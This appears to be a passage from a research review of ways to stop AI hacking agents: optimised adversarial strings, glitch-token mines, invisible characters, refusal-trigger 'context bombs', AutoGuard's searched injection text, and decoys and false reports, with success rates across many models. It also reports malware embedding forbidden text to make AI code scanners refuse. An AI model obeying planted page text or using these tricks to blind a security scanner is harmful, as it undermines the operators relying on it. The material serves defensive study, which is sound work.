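| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The test used only 20 of the 80 pairs of user task and injected command, chosen because the strings had worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time. Across all 80, single-task strings succeeded on Qwen3-4B 23.0% of the time and universal strings 24.1%.

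The universal column is more relevant to a defender, who can't tailor a string to the agent's task. Universal strings also held up better on the larger Qwen models, losing between 24% and 53% of their original success rate, while single-task strings lost at least 60%. Some of this transfer may be due to the command in the middle of the string. On Qwen3-4B, the command without the optimised tokens around it worked about a quarter of the time in one of the four simulated workplaces and a fifth of the time in another.

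The strings were also slow to produce. A universal string took about 22 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Universal plain-language injections written by GPT-5 took 2.4 hours and worked nearly twice as often as the strings on Qwen3-4B.

### When the defender knows the model

A search for an optimised string can be very effective if the defender has the attacker's exact model. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to improve on more than 30 existing search methods, then tested the results on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 hardened against prompt injection. The best new methods made the model print a chosen word in 100% of tests, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The agents had developed these methods on small, unrelated models, so the methods transferred, but each string came from a search on Meta-SecAlign itself. Hardening evidently doesn't remove this weakness from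 a model whose weights the defender can download. However, the searches had the full text of the conversation, and making a model print one word is easier than derailing an agent partway through an intrusion.

Poor transfer helps a defender who wants to identify a model. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024; unrelated to the TRAP benchmark) asked models for a random number and added a suffix that made one model give a number chosen in advance. The search for a suffix ran for 1,500 steps, partly to overfit it on purpose, and excluded digits and number words so that the suffix wouldn't give other models a hint. With four-digit numbers, suffixes worked on the model they were made for 95.2% of the time for Llama-2-7B, 97.0% for Vicuna-7B and 100% for Guanaco-7B. Other models gave the chosen number at most 0.2% of the time. When a suffix worked on a 7B model, the 13B version of that model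 never gave the chosen number.

Gubri and colleagues considered companies that want to know whether someone is using their model without permission and can ask it a question directly. A defender facing an attacking agent would have to get it to answer, perhaps by putting the request for the number on a decoy login page. The agent's instructions, which the defender hasn't seen, could also interfere with the suffix. Some changes to Llama 2's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) made the suffix much less reliable.

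Fine-tuning may also reduce transfer. *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes transferred much less well between a model and a version adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of extra weights. That adaptation is a defence designed to hinder suffix searches, so ordinary fine-tuning might reduce transfer less.

### Rare tokens

Some strings disrupt a model without any optimisation because the model never properly learned their tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and on less data. A sequence of characters that is common in the tokenizer's data becomes a token, but if it rarely appears in the model's training text, the model learns little about it. These "glitch tokens" can cause garbled or invented output.

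*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes a defence against AI hacking agents. Its software, CHeaT, relies mostly on false information but also uses rare tokens, which the paper calls token mines. The researchers inserted five to ten of these tokens into a password from a hacking exercise and had agents running on three open models read it. Llama-3.1-70B typically repeated the same fragment over and over. Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B produced long runs of nonsense or made up a password. The study gives examples of these failures but no success rate, so it isn't clear how reliable a mine would be in a real intrusion.

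Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) find the tokens with software that feeds a model its entire vocabulary and has GPT-4o judge the replies. In their *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, they advise rerunning the scan for a different architecture or vocabulary. A token that is rare in Llama's vocabulary may not exist in another model's, and the other tokenizer will then split the same characters into familiar pieces. But a fine-tuned or uncensored copy of Llama 3.1 normally keeps the original vocabulary and most of the original weights, so a token that derails the original has a reasonable chance of working on the copy.

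Injection hardening shouldn't do much against a token mine, since there is no instruction to ignore. Direct repairs are a bigger threat to the mine. *GlitchProber* (2024) found that glitch tokens cause abnormal activity inside a model and fixed some of them by adjusting that activity as the model ran. *GlitchPatch* (2026) splits the offending text into different tokens and leaves the model's weights alone. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues told Meta, Mistral and Falcon's developer about the mines in April 2025, and suggested that models stop generating when their confidence suddenly drops.

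### Characters that people and models copy differently

CHeaT's character tricks depend much less on the model. A text file can contain characters that an editor doesn't display, such as old control codes, and others that appear on screen but that a model tends to ignore. A person copying a password from the screen and a model reading the raw text can therefore end up with different passwords. If an intruder tries one of them on a decoy account, the defender can tell whether the intruder was a person or a model. Similarly, a link with invisible letters at the end can lead a person to one address and a model to another.

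Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested 11 such characters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. They inserted a character one to 20 times at random positions in a password, asked each model for the password, and counted a detection if the answer differed from what a person had copied from a text editor. They chart each model's detection rates but don't give the numbers. Effectiveness varied by character, but some worked consistently on all four models.

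This probably generalises better than a token mine because any discrepancy works, so the defender doesn't have to predict whether a model will drop the hidden character, copy it or replace it. Using the same characters to hide information, such as a software version number, requires the model to make a more specific mistake, and the study describes GPT-4o as robust against that.

The password test also has weaknesses. It compared the models with a person using one editor, and another program might copy the text differently. An agent can avoid retyping the password by writing a script that reads it straight from the file. An attacker could set the harness to strip out unusual characters, although Ayzenshteyn and colleagues point out that this can damage legitimate text, such as Russian. The four models date from 2024, so the characters need retesting on current models.

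At best, a hidden character reveals that the intruder is an AI agent, without stopping it. To disrupt the agent with an optimised string or a token mine, the defender has to guess which model it runs on. The most reliable results also require the model's weights, which rules out a direct search on Claude or GPT. Mines may still be worth planting for the few open-weight models that intruders use most, as long as the defender's own AI tools don't read the same files. An agent running on any other model will most likely treat the mine as a strange password and continue.

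## Refusal triggers and why they depend on the model and its provider

A refusal trigger exploits a safety measure that developers built on purpose and intend to keep, whereas rare tokens exploit a defect they would like to repair. The run stops either because the model declines to continue or because the provider's filter cuts it off. The harness gets no next command in either case, but which of the two stopped the run greatly affects whether the same text will stop a different agent.

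### Trained refusals and provider filters

Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. This training changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets its tendency to refuse, whatever harness they use, unless someone has removed that tendency.

A provider's filter is a separate program on the provider's servers that checks the model's input, output, or both. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that check Claude's answer as it is generated. If they find a violation, the answer stops there with a "refusal" label. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, the agent's turn ends and the session goes idle. Because the filter isn't part of the model's weights, an open-weight model runs without it on another company's servers or an attacker's own machine.

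Suppose a filter stops a run with probability *f*, and the model refuses with probability *m* if the filter lets the text through. The chance that a refusal trigger works is

1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *m*)

If *f* is 90% and *m* is 20%, the trigger stops 92% of runs. If the attacker moves the same model to a private machine, *f* falls to zero and the trigger stops only 20% of runs. In an uncensored copy, *m* is also close to zero. A defender who tested only the hosted version would measure 92% and might attribute all of it to the model.

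It can be hard to tell from the outside which of the two has happened, but an error message in place of an answer suggests a filter. An error about risky content ended the DeepSeek run in Tracebit's cloud account, and it looks like that error came from a filter.

### Malware authors used refusal triggers first

Some of the clearest evidence about filters comes from attacks on defenders. Many software teams ask a language model to inspect code packages before installing them, and malware authors have begun to include messages aimed at the model. At first they tried to persuade it to approve the file. The Hacker News (2025) reported on one such package, uploaded in February 2024 and downloaded almost 19,000 times. It contained a message to any AI reader that the code was legitimate and tested.

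By June 2026, some malware writers were trying to stop the model from giving any verdict. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, examined a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through JavaScript packages. The file opened with fake classified documents about weapons, followed by the disguised malicious code. A model that refused because of the opening would never report on the rest, and a badly designed scanner might record the missing answer as a pass. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* describes a related strain in which the security firm Socket found text about biological and nuclear weapons. Ordinary malware detection still works against this trick, according to an analysis quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*.

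Cohen, who works for the software security company JFrog, gave the same Shai-Hulud file to several models. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in the chatbot, through the API (the interface that programs use) and in the coding agent Claude Code. Gemini's filter blocked it through the API, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read the whole file and pointed out the planted text and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, the model visibly described the malware correctly until the filter replaced the answer with a refusal.

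The Gemini result shows that whether a refusal trigger works can depend even on how the model is accessed. An attacker's harness would normally use the API, so a defender who tested the text only in a chatbot would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Cohen doesn't report the number of trials and warns that the results will change as companies adjust their filters. But on this evidence, the same weapons text planted in a decoy would have worked only if the intruder used Claude or Gemini.

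### A test string that forces a refusal

The ideal refusal trigger is one that the model's developer guarantees, and for a while Anthropic published one. Its 2025 documentation gave a fixed string that developers could put in a prompt to test how their software handled a refusal. The string had no dangerous meaning, so a defender could have stored it without embarrassment.

Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, points out that an agent stopped this way runs no further tools. Nick Frichette notes on Hacking the Cloud that the string could keep causing refusals until someone resets the conversation, so a harness that retries without a reset gets the same refusal. Frichette presents this mainly as a way to sabotage other people's applications, and lists a case in which malware carried the string.

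As an anti-agent payload, the string would have worked only on Claude, and an attacker could have programmed the harness to delete it. zabuqasem's *Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String* describes the behaviour as patched, so the string may no longer work at all. A developer can withdraw a test string without making the model less safe. A trigger that relies on a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, should last longer because disabling it would mean weakening a safety filter.

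### Tracebit's July 2026 test

Tracebit's context bombs are triggers of this kind. In an earlier test, Tracebit found that the best agents took a critical action in its cloud account within 14 minutes on average, and that decoys gave the defender only about eight minutes' warning. Tracebit wanted a decoy that would also stop the agent. It looked for text short enough to fit in a password field or a database column, and mild enough that companies would be willing to store it. It mostly avoided text about hacking, because an agent that has reached the decoy has already shown it will hack.

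Most candidate strings failed. According to Tracebit, a string that causes a refusal in an otherwise empty prompt usually does nothing in the middle of an attack, when the model's context already contains tens of thousands of tokens of other text. The company therefore screened candidates on agents doing routine maintenance in a small simulated cloud account, and moved only the strings that worked to the full account. Many strings worked better with ordinary prompt injection techniques, such as urgent warnings or fake code comments, so some of the context bombs were part refusal trigger and part embedded command.

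The 152 runs used three Chinese models (GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek 4 Pro) and two Western ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8). The share of runs in which the agent took full control of the account fell from 57% to 5%, and the share in which it also left itself a lasting way back in fell from 36% to 1%. The agent completed at least one of the account's ten possible attack paths in 15% of runs, down from 91%. An agent could still do some harm before it found the decoy, such as moving from one identity to another or reading particular secrets.

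Payloads about dangerous biological subjects worked on the two Western models, Opus 4.8 and Gemini. Without a payload, Opus gained full control in 93% of runs and Gemini completed at least one attack path in 90%. With a payload, both rates fell to zero. Tracebit had the most success against the Chinese models with Chinese-language text about politically sensitive subjects. GLM's rate of gaining full control fell from 64% to 6%. The share of runs in which the model completed at least one attack path fell from 100% to 13% for DeepSeek and from 80% to 22% for Kimi.

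Tracebit limits the claim about political subjects to Chinese models running on Chinese providers' servers. But GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, so an attacker can run it privately, as Hugging Face did when commercial filters blocked its attack logs. The study doesn't separate filter blocks from trained refusals, so it can't show how much of the effect would remain if the model ran privately.

In early tests, the strings kept their effect in about 90% of cases after Tracebit encoded them in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. This suggests that simple filters on incoming text aren't the whole explanation, at least for some models, because a filter that only searched the raw input for forbidden words would have missed the encoded strings. The model itself may have decoded the text and refused, or a filter may have caught the decoded text in the model's output.

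Tracebit selected strings that worked on leading models, matched the topic to the model, and then reported results for the same models, so the drop from 57% to 5% doesn't measure transfer. Tracebit doesn't report how often a biological string stopped DeepSeek or a political one stopped Opus, and it advises tailoring the topic to the model. In Cohen's test, a passage about weapons didn't stop DeepSeek, which gives some reason to doubt that biological text would.

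The samples are small too. If the company divided the 152 runs about evenly, each model had roughly 15 runs with a payload and 15 without. A model that fails all 15 runs with a payload could still have a true success rate of up to 18% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The company also discarded runs that failed for unrelated reasons, such as a model being unavailable. This is a normal precaution, but it requires careful judgement when the payload itself can make a provider return an error.

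Tracebit's tests leave out several important models. The company couldn't yet test OpenAI's models reliably, and its special permission to use Anthropic's models for hacking research covered only Opus. The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 kept that model out of the tests entirely. Tracebit also didn't test uncensored models.

Tracebit also has a commercial interest in the result, because it now offers context bombs as an option in its decoys. It has published the strings, so other people can check its claims, but attackers can also study the strings. Tracebit's October study, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), widened the term "context bomb" to cover other traps. It excluded refusals and provider blocks from its results, so it doesn't update these figures.

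### How AutoGuard searches for a text that works on many models

Tracebit adapted its text to particular models. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) automated the search for a single text that would work on many models. Their method, AutoGuard, generates text for websites to hide in their pages. The text is meant to stop malicious agents that, for example, collect personal details or look for security holes. They have revised the paper heavily since its first version.

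A model called the Defender writes a candidate text meant to activate an agent's safety training. An agent running on one of five other models then tries to carry out a malicious request on a page that contains the text. Another model, the Scorer, counts a success only if the agent explicitly refuses and fails to achieve the malicious goal. If the text fails, the Defender revises it based on what went wrong. The search continues until 100 candidates have each succeeded at least once.

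A bandit algorithm then chooses among the 100. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines but has to pay for every pull. Like the gambler, the algorithm has to divide its tries between candidates that have done well and candidates that might do better. In each of 500 rounds, it picks one candidate and tests it ten times. The ten tests cover ten jailbreak patterns, and each of the five models takes part twice. The reward for round *t* is

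*r*ₜ = (1/10) Σ *s*ᵢ (1 + 0.1 *D*ᵢ + 0.1 *A*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the ten tests, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the text stopped the agent and 0 if it didn't. *D*ᵢ is the failure rate of earlier payloads on that model, and *A*ᵢ is their failure rate against that jailbreak pattern. If a text succeeds where *D*ᵢ is 0.8 and *A*ᵢ is 0.5, the success counts as 1 + 0.08 + 0.05, or 1.13. The bonus favours texts that work in hard cases, but it adds at most 20%.

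Each candidate has a weight *w*, and its probability *p* of being picked is its share of the total weight. After testing a candidate, the algorithm multiplies its weight by

exp(−*η* (1 − *r*ₜ) / (*p* + *γ*))

so a low reward makes the candidate less likely to come up again. The constant *η* sets how fast the weights change. Dividing by *p* makes up for the fact that unlikely candidates get fewer tries, and the small constant *γ* keeps the result from becoming enormous when *p* is tiny. With 100 candidates and 500 rounds, the average candidate gets only five rounds, or 50 tests, so the winner may owe something to luck.

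The winning text looks like an official policy notice. It states that the agent has no permission to use the page and includes instructions to refuse every request and end the session, so it is both a refusal trigger and an embedded command. The text also stopped many legitimate agents in the paper's tests.

### Transfer or joint fitting

Whether AutoGuard's results count as transfer depends on which models its search used. The February 2026 version of the paper reported refusals in 80.9% of runs, compared with 20.9% for a plain injection, and an attacker success rate that fell from 78% to 9.1%. These tests used new malicious requests but the same five models as the search. The result shows that one text can work on all five models, but not that it will work on a model outside the search.

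In the current version, no model was used in both the search and the tests. The search used GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4.1. The tests used Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and an uncensored version of Qwen3.5, each with 550 malicious requests. Lee and colleagues compared AutoGuard with three other payloads: a hand-written order to stop, formatted like a system message; a legal notice that cites computer misuse laws; and a string optimised on a small Llama model. They placed the payload on the second page the agent opened.

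The table gives payload success rates for an agent that reads pages as text. A run counts as a success if the agent refused and stopped as soon as it encountered the payload. The rates exclude runs in which the agent refused before encountering the payload.

| Payload | Grok-4.3 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 | Uncensored Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain injection | 89.4% | 96.6% | 20.4% | 44.9% | 36.4% |
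| AutoGuard | 74.4% | 82.8% | 22.4% | 47.8% | 39.5% |
| Legal notice | 27.9% | 73.5% | 3.1% | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Optimised string | 5.0% | 11.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

AutoGuard's text works on models that weren't used in the search. Its highest rates were on GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3, probably because those two models comply more readily with text of this sort. They are also close relatives of two models used in the search, but the plain injection, which didn't come from the search, worked best on them too.

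The search itself added very little, though. Across all 13 combinations of model and agent type, AutoGuard averaged 47.1% and the plain injection 46.3%. Most of that lead came from agents whose operator had told them in advance to ignore any text on a page that asked them to stop. On those agents, AutoGuard averaged 16.4% and the plain injection 7.7%. In the February version, AutoGuard's lead was 60 percentage points. Joint fitting may partly explain the drop, but the newer tests may also have used a stronger plain injection, so comparing the two versions doesn't clearly show how much the first result depended on familiar models.

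The search also seems to have fitted the text to particular kinds of request. It used reworded versions of the test requests from three of the eight scenarios: collecting personal details, writing divisive content and scanning a site for vulnerabilities. It did not use the other five, which include cybercrime and harassment. Averaging the paper's figures for those five gives AutoGuard 5% on Gemma 4 and 12% on Qwen3.6, compared with 34% and 25% for the plain injection. Yet AutoGuard was slightly ahead on both models over all eight scenarios, so it must have done much better than the plain injection on the three used in the search.

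Some agents would have stopped without any payload. GPT-5.2 completed only 38% of the malicious requests on clean pages, compared with 93% for Grok-4.3, so the Grok figures are easier to interpret. The agents' written reasoning suggests that the payload usually caused the stops. In the AutoGuard runs behind the table, the reasoning cited the planted text in 88% to 94% of stops.

These agents also encountered the payload on the second page they opened, before they had collected much other text. Tracebit had strings fail deep in a run, which suggests that AutoGuard would do worse against an agent that had been exploring a network for hours. Lee and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits, because a real agent might never visit the page with the payload or might drop the payload before the model reads the page.

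### What still works on an uncensored model

The last column of the table shows that the uncensored Qwen3.5 almost never refused a malicious request on its own, yet AutoGuard stopped it 39.5% of the time. This seems to conflict with Schneier's objection that context bombs need a model with guardrails.

AutoGuard often works on an uncensored model because its text is an order. Uncensoring removes a model's reluctance to deal with forbidden subjects, but the model still follows instructions, as it must to be useful as an agent. Lee and colleagues argue that uncensoring changes how a model responds to its user's requests but not how it handles text from web pages. Both AutoGuard and the plain injection resemble messages from a developer or platform, and the uncensored model often obeyed them.

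Lee and colleagues describe the legal notice as containing no instructions aimed at language models, and attribute its failure to the loss of the model's trained respect for the law. However, a paragraph in the full text, in their appendix, orders any AI model to stop immediately, so an order alone was evidently not enough. The notice is written as if it came from the website's owner, who has no authority over the agent, while the two successful payloads are written as if they came from the system that runs it. That difference in apparent authority probably matters as much as the appeal to the law.

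Comparing the uncensored model with the ordinary Qwen3.6 gives a rough idea of how much uncensoring weakens these defenses. The plain injection and AutoGuard each lost less than a fifth of their effectiveness on the uncensored model, while the legal notice's effectiveness fell from 14.1% to almost zero. The two models come from different Qwen versions, so uncensoring may not explain all of the difference.

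On the uncensored model, AutoGuard's success rate averaged 6% across requests involving bias, cybercrime, harassment and illegal activity, compared with about 28% for the plain injection. For cybercrime, the category closest to an intrusion, the rates were 14% and 48%. A defender who expects an uncensored model would probably do better with the plain injection than with the text AutoGuard's search selected.

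None of these tests used a pure refusal trigger, such as a passage about dangerous biology with no instructions attached. Such a passage should do almost nothing to an uncensored model that an attacker runs privately, because the model would not refuse it and no filter would block it. If a company hosted the same model behind a filter, the passage might still stop the run. Tracebit's mixed strings, which add commands to the sensitive subject, might also keep some of their effect, though none of these studies tested this.

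The payloads that did stop the uncensored model worked as embedded commands, so how long they keep working will depend on how well models are hardened against prompt injection. Someone who strips out a model's refusals has every reason to keep that hardening.

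## False information and decoys

An agent that finds a fake password tries it because it believes the password is real and useful to an intruder, not because it was instructed to. Injection hardening doesn't target that mistaken belief. No training can teach an attacking agent to ignore data altogether, because most of what it learns about a target comes from the target's own systems. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of agents and fake credentials, uses ordinary fake assets with no hidden instructions so that the defence doesn't depend on how a particular model responds to prompts.

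How much results vary between models depends on what the defender wants the agent to do. Most agents eventually interact with a decoy. Persuading an agent to leave a real target alone is harder, and models differ much more in how they respond.

### The main forms

A defender can lie about the real targets. CHeaT, defence software that also plants rare tokens and hidden characters, can add a log entry saying that administrators have fixed every known flaw. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that an agent that read such an entry gave up on flaws it had planned to try. The entry worked even in an unusual place, such as the code of a web page, because the model retained the claim and used it at every later step. Tracebit has a more elaborate version, a fake report from an earlier security test that labels the account's real weak points as decoys.

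Fake weaknesses draw the agent towards something worthless. A false version number, for example, can make a server appear to have a well-known flaw. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues noticed that agents preferred widely publicised flaws, probably because so many tutorials in the training data describe them. Fake credentials and private links work in the same way. Agents often followed a link even when its address labelled it as a trap.

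Some decoys exploit an agent's persistence by drawing it into an endless search. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT, an attacking agent, a file server on which one promising folder led to 250 more, each inside the last. In 20 trials, the agent consistently reached the deepest folder. They also planted three files in a loop, each referring the reader to the next for a password. GPT-4o recognised the loop but followed it again to "double check". After three rounds it began to invent hidden files, and after eight, hidden credentials.

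Dead ends waste an agent's effort on tasks that gain it nothing, such as guessing the password of an account that doesn't exist or breaking the encryption on a worthless file. Very large outputs can also waste its time. When PentestGPT ran a command that listed more than 2,000 files, every later step took about 60 times as long because the harness kept the whole list in the model's context.

False information isn't always easy to distinguish from embedded commands. CHeaT can leave a note from one employee to another recommending a program, which the agent then runs. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues class this as false information because the note doesn't address the agent, and the agent runs the program believing it will help the attack. But a model trained to distrust instructions in data may well reject such a note. Payloads designed to make the agent run something worked 75% of the time on GPT-4o,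 while Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided the commands 44% of the time.

### CHeaT on four models

Eleven of CHeaT's 15 techniques rely on false information. Only one, which gives the agent a new role or goal, requires prompt injection.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues wrote and refined their payloads on GPT-4o, then tested them on three other models. They put 249 payloads into each of 17 places where an agent might look, such as file names, web pages, configuration files and login banners. This produced 4,233 pieces of text, which they gave to three attacking agents. The table shows the average payload success rates.

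| Model | All techniques, all places | Ten best techniques, ten best places | Five best techniques, five best places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (used to write the payloads) | 55% | 86% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 80% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 80% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 71% | 76% |

Over the full set, the payloads worked slightly better on the three new models than on the one they came from, whereas the optimised strings lost most of their effect on new models. The two right-hand columns are less informative because the researchers chose the best techniques and places from these same results, so the rates would probably be lower on new payloads.

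The measure of success also makes transfer look easier than it is. All three agents use one copy of the model to summarise what their tools return and another to plan from the summary. The researchers counted a piece of false information as a success once it entered the agent's notes, whether or not the agent acted on it. But a model that writes down a false version number has only summarised its input accurately, and a better model might do so more reliably. Long lists of nonexistent flaws had the highest success rate, and they put a great deal of false information into the notes at once.

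Adding prompt-injection language to the payloads usually made them less effective. It helped in a few cases, such as convincing the agent that a machine had no flaws, but more often the model or its provider recognised the manipulation, which exposed the trap. A defender who adds a command to believable false information may therefore make the agent less likely to believe it.

A more demanding test used 11 practice machines. The researchers ran PentestGPT on each machine three times without payloads and three times with ten payloads planted. Across all the runs in their table, the agent identified a way in during 19 of 33 runs without payloads and none of 33 with them. It never identified a way into three of the machines even without payloads, so its failures on those can't be attributed to CHeaT. The fake flaws, credentials and web addresses filled the agent's notes, and the agent spent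 its effort on them.

This test used only GPT-4o, the model on which the researchers had developed the payloads. CHeaT therefore shows that false information gets into the notes of several models and can stop an attack by one of them, but not that the same payloads would have stopped an attack by the other three.

### Whether the weaknesses will last

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that CHeaT should keep working because the weaknesses come from how language models are built. Training a model to predict the next token favours common patterns, which explains why models are drawn to famous flaws. The model has no internal way to verify a statement, so it tends to accept what it reads. It uses long inputs unevenly and can miss an important detail among distractions. It writes one token at a time, which encourages it to follow a single path to the end. Because it must produce something plausible,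 it invents an answer when it doesn't have one.

The researchers tested the claim about long inputs. PentestGPT keeps a list of possible tasks, and they started it with an obviously valuable one, logging in with verified credentials. They then added fake flaws, fictitious ports and other worthless leads. As the list grew to about 10,000 tokens, or 60 tasks, the share of correct choices fell from 100% to around 20%. All four models could accept at least 128,000 tokens, so the whole list, including the right task, still fit in their input.

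The same study also argues that an agent of any architecture working in an unfamiliar system has to act on information it can't fully check. It can't make progress without trusting some of what it finds, so the defender can mislead it. Tracebit similarly predicts that developers will struggle to train a very effective attacker that doesn't fall for deception, though it admits that, as a company selling deception, it is "naturally biased".

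The architectural argument is the weaker of the two. It may explain why a tendency exists, but not how strong it is or whether training can reduce it. A model that can't verify a password internally can still use its tools to try it. An attacker whose model writes one token at a time can still explore several paths at once, since a harness can run several agents in parallel. The argument about imperfect information is harder to rebut, but it applies to human intruders too, and experienced ones learn to ignore obvious bait. If agents learned to do the same, checking false information would still take them some time, but it would stop fewer attacks.

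### Bait tested on 21 models and 47 people

*Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai, tests newer models with an exercise designed for people. The company's white paper *Hacking the Hackers* is based on it. Each of 21 models from ten providers received 174 snapshots of what an intruder might see early in an attack, such as file listings and web traffic, and marked the lines it would attack and the lines that looked like traps. The paper compares the models' answers with those of 47 human security testers in an earlier study.

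The models attacked the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the people. Individual models ranged from 61% (Kimi K2 Thinking) to 92% (four models, including Claude Opus 4.6). The models also identified more of the real weaknesses (77.6%, compared with 44% for the people), so general incompetence doesn't explain why they attacked the traps.

These results are good evidence of transfer because the traps came from a framework designed for human hackers and weren't tuned to any of the 21 models. They still worked on every model more often than on the average person. The most obvious bait, such as exposed credentials and keys, worked 83% to 100% of the time.

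*Hacking the Hackers* puts the most emphasis on what it calls the recognition–action gap. When models described something as a trap in their reasoning, they went on to attack a trap 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and fell for 68%. Across all models, recognising traps had almost no correlation with avoiding them.

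The quoted examples make this gap less striking. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 suspects that an ancient version number is a honeypot and probes it anyway. In another, Kimi K2.5 correctly identifies two lines as decoys and acts on that suspicion by attacking a different line, which is also a trap. If the 73% includes answers like Kimi's, it overstates how often models attack something they have just identified as bait.

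Attacking a suspected trap can also be a reasonable choice. Trying a password is worthwhile whenever *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the agent's estimate of the probability that the password is real, *V* is the value of access and *c* is the expected loss from an attempt. In the questionnaire, *c* was close to zero, because nothing happened to a model that marked a trap. In a real network, *c* includes the risk of raising an alarm, so an agent that cares about alarms might avoid bait that it would mark on a questionnaire. *Rouxii* (2026) also found that just telling an agent about deception can change its behaviour a great deal.

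*Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstrMD, 2026) points out that each model also answered in a single turn, with one fixed prompt and no tools or memory. The test measures what looks attractive at the start of an attack. It can't show whether an agent would have checked the bait, wasted time on it or moved on after one failed login.

Results for individual models give mixed support to the idea that the weakness will last. *Hacking the Hackers* concludes that greater capability doesn't bring resistance. That seems right across the whole group, since some small models fell for fewer traps than the leading ones. But newer versions did better in two families. The rate dropped from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. Kimi's rate rose from 61% for K2 Thinking to 92% for K2.5. Even the lowest of these rates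 is well above the human average.

Decoys can distract people from real weaknesses, but this benefit disappeared with the models. Human testers marked 22% fewer of the real weaknesses when a snapshot contained traps, while the models showed no significant change and usually marked both the traps and the weaknesses. This is partly due to the test format, since marking an extra line took no time away from anything else. But a real attacker can also run agents in parallel, so a defender shouldn't assume that a decoy will keep an attack away from the real target.

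### Tracebit's October 2026 test

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* reports a test in which agents had to act on what they found. Each agent started with limited access to an Amazon cloud account and had two hours to explore it. Tracebit counted how many of nine objectives the agent reached, such as reading protected data, running code or gaining more privileges. It tested seven models with nine traps, one at a time and all together, in 773 runs, or roughly ten for each model in each condition.

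The runs without these traps still contained ordinary decoys that raised an alert when touched, so any difference between the two conditions comes from what the traps added beyond those decoys.

With all nine traps in place, the average number of objectives reached per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23, and the share of runs that reached at least one objective fell from 70 in 71 to 13 in 70. The effect differed widely between models. GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek together went from 39 successful runs in 40 to none in 40. The other three models succeeded in all 31 of their runs without the traps. With the traps, GLM succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, Claude Opus in 3 and GPT-6 Astra in 8.

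With the traps in place, Astra reached 1.1 objectives per run, down from 2.4, but it still accounted for about 11 of the roughly 16 objectives that the seven models reached in total. Each model had only ten runs, so a model that failed in all ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. But chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0 in 10 and 8 in 10.

That spread counts against the strong form of the argument from architecture. All seven are language models that read untrusted data and write one token at a time, yet the same false information stopped some of them completely and Astra only occasionally. Tracebit reports that more capable models have been harder to deceive. It also expects its research to enter training data soon, which would let future models learn about these specific traps.

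#### One false report

The fake security report alone accounted for most of the effect. On GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, adding only the report cut successful runs from 39 in 40 to 2 in 40. Some agents believed its warnings and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched. In Honeyquest, by contrast, traps didn't draw models away from real targets. This is probably because Honeyquest's bait only competed for attention, so an agent could pursue both the bait and the real target, whereas the report made false claims about the real target that gave agents a reason to avoid it.

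Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it. Tracebit doesn't explain why, but a report that names the real weak points may show an agent that doesn't believe the warning where to look. If so, a false report that fails to deceive may give away the targets. A fake password doesn't carry that risk, and an intruder who sees through it has still lost a few seconds.

#### Delay carried over better than prevention

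All seven models took between 2.8 and 8.9 times as long with the nine traps in place. Astra, the hardest to stop, had the largest increase, from 9 minutes to 81, and its average cost rose from $5.55 to $21.77 per run. These times include useful work and anything the agent did after reaching an objective, so a longer run doesn't always mean the agent reached an objective later. But none of the 70 runs with all the traps reached an objective in the first five minutes, compared with 41 of 71 runs without them.

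Single traps could slow an attack without preventing it. With a trap that used several stages of encryption, GLM took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first objective instead of four, but it succeeded in all ten runs. In another case, GLM detected that a decoy API had effectively endless pages but kept investigating, going through 825 pages that contained the same six fragments. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues observed similar behaviour in GPT-4o, a model about two years older, which detected a loop and then repeated it.

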